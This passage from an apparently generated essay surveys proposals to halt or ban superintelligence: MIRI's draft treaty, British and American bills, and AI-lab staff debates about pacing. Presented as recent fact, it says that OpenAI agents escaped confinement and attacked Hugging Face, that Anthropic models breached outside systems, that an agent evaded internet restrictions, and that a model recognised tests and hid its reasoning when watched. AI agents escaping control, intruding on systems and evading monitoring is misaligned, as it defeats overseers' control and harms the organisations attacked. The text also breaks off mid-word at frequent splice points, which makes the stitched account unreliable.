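A limit on computation would not last if researchers kept finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴·² ≈ 10²²

in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then train it in about a week, without anyone's approval. Eventually, home computers might be enough. A single discovery can also speed this up. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

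The coalition would therefore ban research that advances general AI or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and want the ban to be as narrow as possible. They think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. The ban is still the least certain part of the plan because new ideas, unlike chips, may leave nothing for inspectors to find. It might also drive researchers out of contact with one another, as Yudkowsky warned in 2001.

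#### Responding to violations

The coalition would presume that anyone who trained an AI above the limits without permission was trying to build a superintelligence. It would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, which would also give them a reason to join. If a project continued anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting it by other means. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. They consider a single superintelligence outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

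A member could also leave openly and race to build a superintelligence. It might need little time, because the draft agreement would let existing chips keep running. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries much longer to respond, since rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

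They also acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers. They answer that racing is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever builds it, perhaps fewer than ten people. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks companies can align a superintelligence, but it matters much less on MIRI's own view, since MIRI expects that nobody would control the machine.

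### What people would do during the halt

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems and agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protections against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. MIRI thinks such a project would probably kill everyone if it started now, so researchers would have to agree on the methods first.

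It is hard to see how researchers could show during the halt that it was safe to resume. They could study only existing models, modest new ones, and whatever else the technical body exempted for safety work. MIRI has long argued that success with weak AIs is little evidence about strong ones. If that's right, even an excellent record with the permitted models might not show that it was safe to resume. If such a record would be convincing, then Paul Christiano was right that people can learn a great deal before the first critical try.

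In the January 2024 announcement, Bourgon reported that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They want researchers to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Others at MIRI are more or less hopeful about this. Yudkowsky had liked the idea since 2002.

The proposal would partly avoid the problem of knowing when to resume. An official can check whether a treatment makes people better at difficult mathematics much more easily than they can check whether an unbuilt superintelligence would be benevolent. Bourgon also thought that the risks were far lower and that enhanced humans could provide many of the benefits people expect from AI.

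Several readers of the announcement objected that uploading is probably decades away, while dangerous AI may be only years away. This is a good argument against relying on enhancement instead of a halt, but a weaker one against doing both, since a halt is meant to provide those decades. One reader argued that scientists should start work now, because a halt might not last and they would need to be ready to use the time it gave them.

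Another worried that even a very kind person, uploaded and given superhuman powers for millions of subjective years, could destroy everyone by accident. Nick Bostrom's doubt that intelligence brings goodness also applies here. The danger would be smaller if many people were modestly enhanced at about the same pace, because the others could restrain any one of them. But these people might not be clever enough to solve alignment.

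### A year after publication

By the end of 2025, MIRI reported that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier. Several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, though MIRI conceded that this had not yet led to much action. In January 2026 one of them, Brad Sherman, held up a copy in Congress. That April, Yudkowsky published the post "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction".

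On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year since its publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". By their account, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that it could hack at the level of nation-states by March. They wrote that OpenAI's agents began to escape confinement in May and were attacking other companies by July, and that the agents argued with one another, chose leaders and investigated what would happen to them when their runs ended. The three complained that OpenAI had not admitted even part of this until the end of July.

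These events support the book's claim that training can give AIs aims their makers didn't intend and can't reliably contain. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. People discovered what the agents were doing and could learn from it, as Christiano expects will happen with most failures. Soares would answer that people could do this only because the agents were too weak to stop them.

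The same events also make the draft agreement look dated. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but warned that more capable AI could weaken it. They focused on stopping new training because the existing models did not seem catastrophically dangerous. Once developers have trained a catastrophically dangerous AI, governments also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive inspections. If governments adopted the draft unchanged today, people could keep running models that are much better at hacking than those of 2025.

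Soares still thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough. He told Exame that the two countries should treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear weapons, and that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis. The encouraging signs he mentioned were a remark by Xi Jinping about not losing control of AI, Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, and American export controls on Anthropic's models. The export controls are a doubtful example, since they limit who can use American AI but don't stop American companies from building more of it.

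After the American elections in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI #193*) noted that Zac Hill had joined MIRI. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement because he thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left.

In the interview behind that story, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent but said he did not think it was inevitable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI, and researchers to work on specialised systems for uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

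## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence by law

A ban on superintelligence alone is easier to support than MIRI's proposed halt, because it seems to leave other AI untouched. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence call for such a ban. In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills for one, both of which would restrict much more than superintelligence.

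### Two conditions for lifting the ban

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. An accompanying paragraph says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", then lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction.

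The first condition resembles MIRI's condition for ending a halt. The second would let the public refuse a machine that every expert considered safe. The statement gives no measure for either condition. Hinton and LeCun still disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so someone would have to decide how many dissenters a consensus can include.

The wording also forbids building superintelligence only until both conditions hold, without committing anyone to build it afterward. People who want superintelligence later and people who never want it can therefore sign the same sentence.

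The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories of the open letter, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and his wife Meghan alongside Hinton and Steve Bannon. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. By July 2026 the institute had counted 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the pause letter had, although 5,000 came from a petition by another campaign group, Ekō.

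The institute also published a poll. The blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent agreed with the statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The remaining 31 per cent chose neither. The poll came from the organisation running the campaign, but a gap of 59 points is too large to blame on question wording.

### Two bills and a draft

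ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later. ControlAI advised on that bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. It also has a separate American draft, which its founder, Andrea Miotti, has described in outline.

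| | Sobel's bill | Sanders and Casar's bill | ControlAI's American draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | In Miotti's words elsewhere, autonomous AI that could "outcompete humanity" and that nobody can control |
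| What else it restricts | Improvements in certain dangerous skills; automated AI research | All advanced AI development until new safety rules exist | Other AI development continues |
| International agreement | The home secretary must seek a worldwide ban | American policy must be to pursue one | Miotti wants agreements between countries, backed by deterrence |
| Progress | Second reading set for 13 November 2026 | In committee in early November 2026 | Shown to congressional offices of both parties |

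Sobel's bill has the most detailed international duty. The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would require the home secretary to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year on the negotiations. Someone who developed a superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was larger.

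The American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also make it national policy to coordinate with allies and use export controls to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" and prison terms of up to 20 years, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Their bill also includes what they call a pause on advanced AI development. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Nobody could train or modify such systems, or release new ones, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Since the pause has no end date, it is really a conditional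 halt. A president who disliked the law could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by approving weak rules.

The threshold is ten times the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would remain legal, though MIRI would forbid it. Larger runs could resume once the department had its rules in place, whereas MIRI would wait for scientists to solve alignment.

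Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but that the government did not think a ban was the right approach. Individual MPs' bills seldom pass without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged this one unlikely to get much further than its second reading, the first full debate on a bill.

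The day before Sanders introduced his bill, Donald Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggested that he might not know the word's technical meaning, because he had just announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what the party would do about AI. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

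### Why Miotti rejects pacing

Several AI chief executives responded to the summer's hacking incidents by proposing to pace AI development. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, replied that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand", because if nobody can control a superintelligence, building one later would still be fatal.

He gave more of his reasoning in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, arguing that AI's abilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of how to control it. He also argued that even if one brilliant scientist found a way to control a superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from building one without that method.

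If companies would reach superintelligence in five years at their present speed, halving that speed would give alignment researchers ten years. That isn't enough if alignment needs another twenty years of research, but it is if alignment needs eight, as long as every company slows down and uses the solution. Miotti's claim that pacing would do nothing therefore depends on alignment being very hard, as MIRI believes, or on some company ignoring the solution.

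Miotti also thinks governments have limited time to act. For now, they can watch for a superintelligence project because it would need rare chips and as much electricity as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used freely available satellite images to track the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Better algorithms and smaller chips could make such projects much harder to find within a few years. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's researchers cite, the same project would need about 1/59,000 as much computation after a decade.

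This problem affects a ban as well as pacing, because a ban that permits ordinary AI research will also permit many of the discoveries that make a secret project cheaper. Miotti's answer is a coalition of states rather than a global regulator. Its members would forbid superintelligence at home and use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence to deter everyone else.

Miotti acknowledges that a national law leaves a gap. The British draft would allow work done wholly abroad, so a company could escape the ban by moving its project overseas. Yudkowsky once planned to do this if America banned his project.

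### Defining something nobody has built

Critics of a ban can reasonably ask how legislators can prohibit superintelligence when they can't yet define it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that even artificial intelligence has no universally accepted definition.

Superintelligence is difficult to define, and the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their own definition within three weeks. In their summary of 3 September, they defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September, their definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains. The Future of Life Institute describes companies as aiming for AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

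A system that beat the average adult at 80 per cent of mental tasks and the best expert at 10 per cent would probably be a superintelligence by the first definition. By the second, the answer would depend on whether "human" means an average person or an expert. The system would fall far short of the institute's description.

ControlAI's British draft defines superintelligence by whether an AI could overcome the state, rather than by comparing it with people. This is closer to what the campaigners fear, but a system that could hack the police and intelligence services might qualify even if it could do nothing else. ControlAI and Sobel had used a different definition in an earlier amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that definition required the ability both to escape human oversight and to "upend international stability."

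A test based on what an AI could do to the state also comes too late. Nobody can safely let an AI try to defeat the army to see whether it can, and a developer who finds out by accident may not be able to report it.

In response, ControlAI proposes regulating the steps that lead to superintelligence. Its draft lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An AI counts as having a skill if it can use that skill without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills would count as helping to develop a superintelligence. If the improvement was unintended, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk, but would still have to decide whether the developer had been reckless.

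This gives inspectors something they can measure today, but it also makes the ban much wider than its supporters' speeches suggest. An AI that runs an online shop well enough to pay for its own servers might have the money-making skill. General improvements in programming also tend to make a model better at hacking, so a company would have to show that it had taken precautions against hacking every time it trained a better model. Sobel told the Commons that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. His bill's effect on those benefits depends mainly on regulations that ministers haven't yet written. The draft requires ministers to explain every six months why the precautions go no further than necessary.

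### AI that improves AI

Both bills also try to stop AI from taking over the work of building better AI. Casar told reporters that it was critical for his bill to cover this. In a 20 September column, Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

The objection is that AI researchers already use AI for much of their work, so a ban might catch ordinary research. The British draft tries to separate ordinary research from what it would ban based on who makes the decisions. It would forbid AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

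Under the draft, a researcher could legally ask a model for fifty ways to improve a training method, choose three and approve a plan for testing them. If the model chose the three itself, ran the tests overnight and used the results to plan the next fifty, the researcher could face life in prison. The same would apply if the model were designing safety tests, because the draft counts methods of evaluating AI as AI research.

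Requiring approval seems a modest burden, and the delay is part of the purpose, but researchers would need to know before they started whether an "important stage" meant a month's project or a single experiment. A tired employee might also approve hundreds of plans without reading them. The draft's test for dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its test for automated research has no such phrase. As written, careful researchers could face prison under a rule that a careless company could satisfy by clicking a button.

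### Different reasons for the same ban

Some supporters want superintelligence eventually, or at least don't rule it out. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who raised the idea of an international moratorium in the House of Lords in January 2026, wrote in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that development should proceed only "in a safe and controllable manner". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the American bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

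Sanders raised a different objection in an October column for *The Atlantic*, reported by the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV. He attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human nature. He criticised Sam Altman for writing in 2017 that merging with machines was probably the best outcome for humanity, and Elon Musk for developing brain implants. He agreed with Pope Leo XIV that nothing should ever replace or surpass humanity.

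On this view, a superintelligence that worked perfectly could still be a disaster. Sanders also objects to much of what the early Singularity Institute hoped for, and Yudkowsky and Soares still recommend enhancing human intelligence. All three want governments to stop the same companies, but Sanders would presumably be appalled by how Yudkowsky and Soares plan to use the extra time.

The growth of the coalition is poor evidence that halt advocates have lost their optimism, because many of its newer members may never have shared it. Nobody has counted how many signatories belong to each group, and the statement's wording makes it impossible to tell from their signatures. Even Sanders's position is a little unclear. His bill would make the ban permanent, but Inshe TV says he wants it to last until a federal agency can guarantee that the technology is safe.

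The disagreement makes little practical difference while no such guarantee exists. Someone who shares MIRI's hopes can support a permanent ban now and ask a later Congress to repeal it. If scientists ever agreed that they could build superintelligence safely, some of the ban's supporters would want to build it, and others could still refuse by citing the second condition, public consent.

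## Laboratory staff in 2026: quitting, pacing or staying

While campaigners were drafting laws against superintelligence, people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow down. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission; neither company had intended its AI to do this.

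### A request for brakes

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 initial signatories, all working at companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Dario Amodei was among them. Within days the count had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who noted that the signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company.

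The letter opens by saying that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", then warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that nobody can easily predict how much faster AI would then improve. It urges the American government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

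The letter's signatories want the means to slow down but do not ask anyone to use them yet, so the letter is not a call for a halt. In MIRI's vocabulary, they are asking for something like an off switch. An engineer could sign the letter and keep training stronger models without contradicting herself, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it too.

The request does address a real obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among AI developers that they might soon need to slow down but that no company could risk doing so alone. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week one company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. If companies could check that their rivals had also slowed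 down, each would have less reason to keep going.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the lab employees' open letter the most important in years. He was encouraged partly by the number of insiders willing to sign.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He added that many executives and senior researchers spoke moderately to the press but told him privately that they were afraid, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

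According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

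His post had more than 150 million views within two days, but two writers at *Fortune* were unimpressed. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had been saying the same thing for years. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about it.

Coxon described what his colleagues believed but revealed no secret experiment or hidden accident, and readers could reasonably wonder whether such talk was a way of advertising how powerful Anthropic's products were. But he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. This makes him a more credible witness to his colleagues' fears, though the fears could still be wrong. Forlini's complaint is only partly fair, since NDTV quotes Coxon as saying that preventing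 a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

The best support for Coxon's testimony came from Evan Hubinger, who had stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger had planned the company's paperclip experiment in 2023 and now led its alignment science. He replied publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought present models posed little risk but worried about a superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. Although he believed Anthropic was doing what it could, he admitted that it still lacked "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

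The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this reply more shocking than the resignation. But Hubinger and Coxon hardly disagreed about the danger, though they made different choices about what one worried researcher should do. Hubinger's choice makes sense if his alignment work reduces the risk by more than his presence increases it by helping Anthropic go faster, recruit or look respectable. Neither he nor his critics can measure any of these effects.

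### Amodei's plan for pacing

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian news agency ANI summarised its three steps: AI companies would have outside evaluators working inside them, the industry would coordinate on how fast to advance, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two needed rivals and governments to agree.

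Sam Altman said within hours that he agreed, and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the general direction, according to an Axios story republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Axios reported that by 14 September President Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he hosted the companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

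Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued instead that companies could make AI safer by spending most of their computing power on serving people, and Meta pledged to do so. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, proposes that every frontier developer devote at least 75 per cent of its computing power to users, and cites an estimate that the current share is below 40 per cent.

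That rule would cut the share of computing power left for research and training from about 60 per cent to 25 per cent. But a company whose total computing power doubled every year would regain its original amount of research computing in about fifteen months. A limit on the share would therefore slow research for a while without capping it.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law in a second essay on the subject. According to Ya Libnan, it would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training runs and releases.

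The effect of the wait depends on how much of the work AI is doing. Suppose a company needs four months to build each model and relies entirely on its newest one to do it. A three-month wait would raise the time per model to seven months, cutting the number built in two years from six to between three and four. But if people or an older model could do most of the work in the meantime, the company would lose much less time. The rule would therefore slow development most when each AI builds its successor, which is the situation that frightens Hubinger.

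David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had told the companies they could slow down without anyone's permission, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models could not. That is a good argument for exempting small models, which legislators could do with a training computation threshold like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. It is a weaker argument against a waiting period for the few companies that might soon automate their own research.

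Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected instead to the premise that careful engineering can make the risks very small, which he thought Amodei had asserted without arguing for it. If even the industry's best practices are badly inadequate, he wrote, spreading them is a poor reason for Anthropic to speed up the race.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo the same day. They proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was "vastly beyond our understanding". Such limits require a way to measure progress, and OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A model with lower perplexity is usually more capable, but perplexity doesn't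 directly measure whether the model can break into a computer or design its successor.

### What the companies actually paused

By then both companies had paused some of their work. The relevant parts of AI development are pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
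|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it had better safeguards |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests | Several weeks in the summer |
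| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September pause was the broadest. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, and OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. It set no end date. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model.

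These pauses were real but short, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Rodriguez gives an example from before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Its testers found that about half the time, it could tell they were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. They told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

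Anthropic's winter delay has a different weakness: outsiders cannot check it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for 14 days on research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

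Ya Libnan's article says that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Amodei confirmed part of this in his November essay. Eleven weeks after his first essay, the United States had passed no new law to slow AI development. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have both so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

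### Alexander's case for keeping a fallback

If governments won't act, employees have to decide whether to stop on their own. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI safety community, argued against stopping unilaterally in his post "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters believe that companies and countries worried about alignment must stop even if others continue, and that worried employees must quit, whatever their job and however much better their employer is than its competitors.

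Alexander wants a worldwide pause. His Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China. Under it, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually contain software that let either country stop them. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares this to American rules on addictive medicines, which haven't made those medicines expensive. Like MIRI's draft agreement, Plan A relies on chips that governments can find and inspect.

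But Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen, so people should also prepare a fallback, which he calls Plan C. The companies that take alignment seriously would build as large a lead as they could. When their AI was about to become dangerous, they would agree to pause among themselves, put all their effort into making it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals caught up. This is close to MIRI's 2017 strategy, but with several cooperating companies instead of a single project.

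Alexander thinks SURA would ruin the fallback, because if every worried researcher quit and every careful company stopped, the people who finished first would be those who had never worried. He also thinks it would make a worldwide pause less likely.

How much this matters depends on humanity's chance of surviving without a pause. Suppose a worldwide pause would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival. Suppose also that a wave of resignations and unilateral stops would raise the chance of a pause from 10 to 20 per cent, but lower the chance of surviving without one by five percentage points, because the careful companies would lose ground.

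| Chance of survival without a pause, at first | Overall chance if people stay | Overall chance if people stop |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 76.5% | 74% |
| 50% | 54% | 54% |
| 10% | 18% | 22% |

Alexander is near the top row, and MIRI's leaders are near the bottom. In an exchange that thezvi reprinted, Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent and gave a really good version of Plan C at least a 90 per cent chance of working. So people can agree about what resignations would achieve and still disagree about whether to resign.

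Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Alexander's confidence "extremely wild" because it assumed that a few companies could solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander replied that a really good Plan C was much better than what he expected in practice. This makes his figure more reasonable but weakens his argument, because employees who stay would be protecting the Plan C they are likely to get rather than a really good one.

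### Mowshowitz, Buterin and Irving reply

Mowshowitz started from a simpler position, writing on 2 November, "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He accepted that there could be a good enough reason to continue, but thought the people building it had to supply one. He rejected the excuse that someone else would build it if they didn't. Alexander had compared working at an AI company with paying to use its products, since both help the company to some degree. The comparison appalled Mowshowitz, because a customer contributes only a tiny amount to the danger compared with someone building the AI.

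Someone can accept this moral argument without thinking that alignment is hopeless, and Hubinger's 10 per cent would be more than enough. But they must believe that taking part is wrong even if it might reduce the danger, or at least that such a benefit has to be large and well supported to excuse taking part. Someone who judges actions only by their results can't accept the argument as it stands.

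Mowshowitz therefore also disputed the results. He conceded what he considered Alexander's strongest point, that a worldwide pause is unlikely and much of humanity's chance depends on the fallback. He agreed that the fallback would suffer if every worried person quit, but thought a few more resignations might help it and would certainly help the campaign for a pause. In the example above, if resignations didn't harm the fallback, stopping would be the better choice in every row.

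Coxon's resignation is the best available test, but it is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz credited the Hugging Face attack, Coxon and related events with alarming the companies' staff and alerting Washington, in *The Curve Bends You*, written after an AI conference called The Curve that autumn. More than a thousand employees had already signed the July letter before Coxon quit, so the attack may have mattered more than his resignation. Amodei's first essay came four days after Coxon resigned, but the timing doesn't show that the resignation prompted it.

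The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected to the fallback itself. He thinks Plan C amounts in practice to the cruder demand that America race to dominate everyone else (Vitalik, 2026, *Contra Scott on SURA*). The argument for both is that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and we should therefore build it first. Buterin would rather act on principles that would make the world better if everyone adopted them. Plan C fails that test because any company can believe it is the careful one, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

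According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander replied that his first choice was a pause that included governments and his second was a pause among the careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one. Buterin's test is still a problem for him, because until they agree, each has to go faster to keep its lead.

Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at several AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute, thought Alexander had argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposed that one leading company stop its frontier training and move the researchers to alignment and to improving existing products. If other companies didn't follow, it would resume frontier training. It would still have its safety staff, and it would not have left the race to the least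 careful competitor.

Irving also shows that someone can support a unilateral pause without thinking alignment is hopeless. In an August debate with Irving, recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected that present human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed, yet he favours a company stopping first.

Alexander would rather have companies promise to stop if the others do. Irving doubts that this is any easier to arrange. Each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence how its rivals would respond, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company that has already stopped gives the others something more definite to act on.

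How much a company loses from a failed attempt depends on its lead. A company six months ahead could pause for two months and resume with a four-month lead, but one that was a month ahead would resume in second place. No leading company has tried it so far. Anthropic's six-week delay comes closest, but Anthropic chose it to improve its own security and alignment work and has not made resuming depend on what OpenAI does.

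## Is the pessimism about technology or about institutions?

AI company leaders who would like to slow down keep going because they expect their rivals to. Some people who want a halt think this is the real problem. They trust technology in general but don't trust our civilization to handle AI. MIRI's writers share the doubt that institutions will behave sensibly, but they also think scientists know far too little to build a safe superintelligence, and better institutions would not quickly supply that knowledge. They are much more hopeful about the technology itself, if people ever learn to build it safely.

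### When everyone acts sensibly

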